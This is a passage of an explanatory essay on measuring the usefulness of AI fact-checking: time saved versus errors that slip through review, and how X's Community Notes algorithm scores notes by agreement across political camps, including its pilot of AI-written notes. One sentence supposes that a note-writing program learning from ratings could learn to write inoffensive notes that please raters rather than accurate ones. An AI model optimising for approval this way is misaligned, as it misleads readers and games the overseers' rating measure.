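Suppose a check takes four hours by hand, reviewing a system's draft takes 40 minutes, and a fact-checker rejects a quarter of the drafts and redoes those checks by hand. The system saves an average of 240 − 40 − 60 = 140 minutes per claim. If reviewing takes three hours because the draft omits the sources of its evidence, the saving is 240 − 180 − 60 = 0. The verdicts, and so the label accuracy, could be the same in both cases. In interviews about an early version of Althea, one user said that its full workflow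 took much longer than just using Google, and Churina and colleagues acknowledge that their redesign didn't solve this.

Time saved is misleading unless researchers also count the errors that get through. Fact-checkers could save a lot of time by approving every draft. If 10 of 100 drafts contain a serious error and the fact-checkers catch 7, they publish 3 drafts with serious errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many errors they make when they work by hand, which an experiment would have to measure on similar claims. To count the errors that fact-checkers miss, researchers can plant some in the drafts, as they do when testing language-model judges.

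### Notes that people on both sides find helpful

Community Notes, the system behind the corrections that users write under posts on X, measures usefulness by asking other users to rate each note. A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide, so X looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. In simplified form, its published algorithm predicts each rating like this:

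predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all these quantities from past ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. If only one camp likes a note, the algorithm attributes that support mainly to viewpoint. The note's helpfulness score reflects the support that viewpoint can't explain, and X displays the note only if this score is high enough.

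If 90 raters from one camp all find a note helpful and 10 from the other camp all reject it, its average rating is 0.90, but giving the two camps equal weight lowers it to 0.50. A second note that 70% of each camp finds helpful scores 0.70 either way. The second note therefore ranks higher when the score is based on agreement across camps, though it would lose a simple vote.

In July 2025, X began a pilot in which AI programs could write notes too. People still rate the notes, and the same rule decides which ones appear. The share of AI-written notes that earn a helpful rating measures usefulness without fact-checker labels. It can't be compared directly with the share for notes by people, because a program may choose easier posts or write about many more of them. A fair test would have people and programs write notes on the same posts, without telling the raters who wrote which.

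Agreement across camps doesn't show that a note is true, since both sides can believe the same myth. A program that learns from the ratings could learn to write notes that offend nobody. An accurate note may also never appear because one side refuses to accept it. Uscinski raised much the same problem about agreement among fact-checkers.

Defenders can reply that the method targets partisan bias, which people who usually disagree are unlikely to share. The experiment by Allen and colleagues offers some support, since politically balanced crowds agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the professionals agreed with each other. The reply is weaker for mistakes that have nothing to do with politics, such as a misdated photo that everyone finds convincing. X could estimate how often such mistakes get through by having specialists check a random sample of the notes that raters approved,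 and some they rejected.
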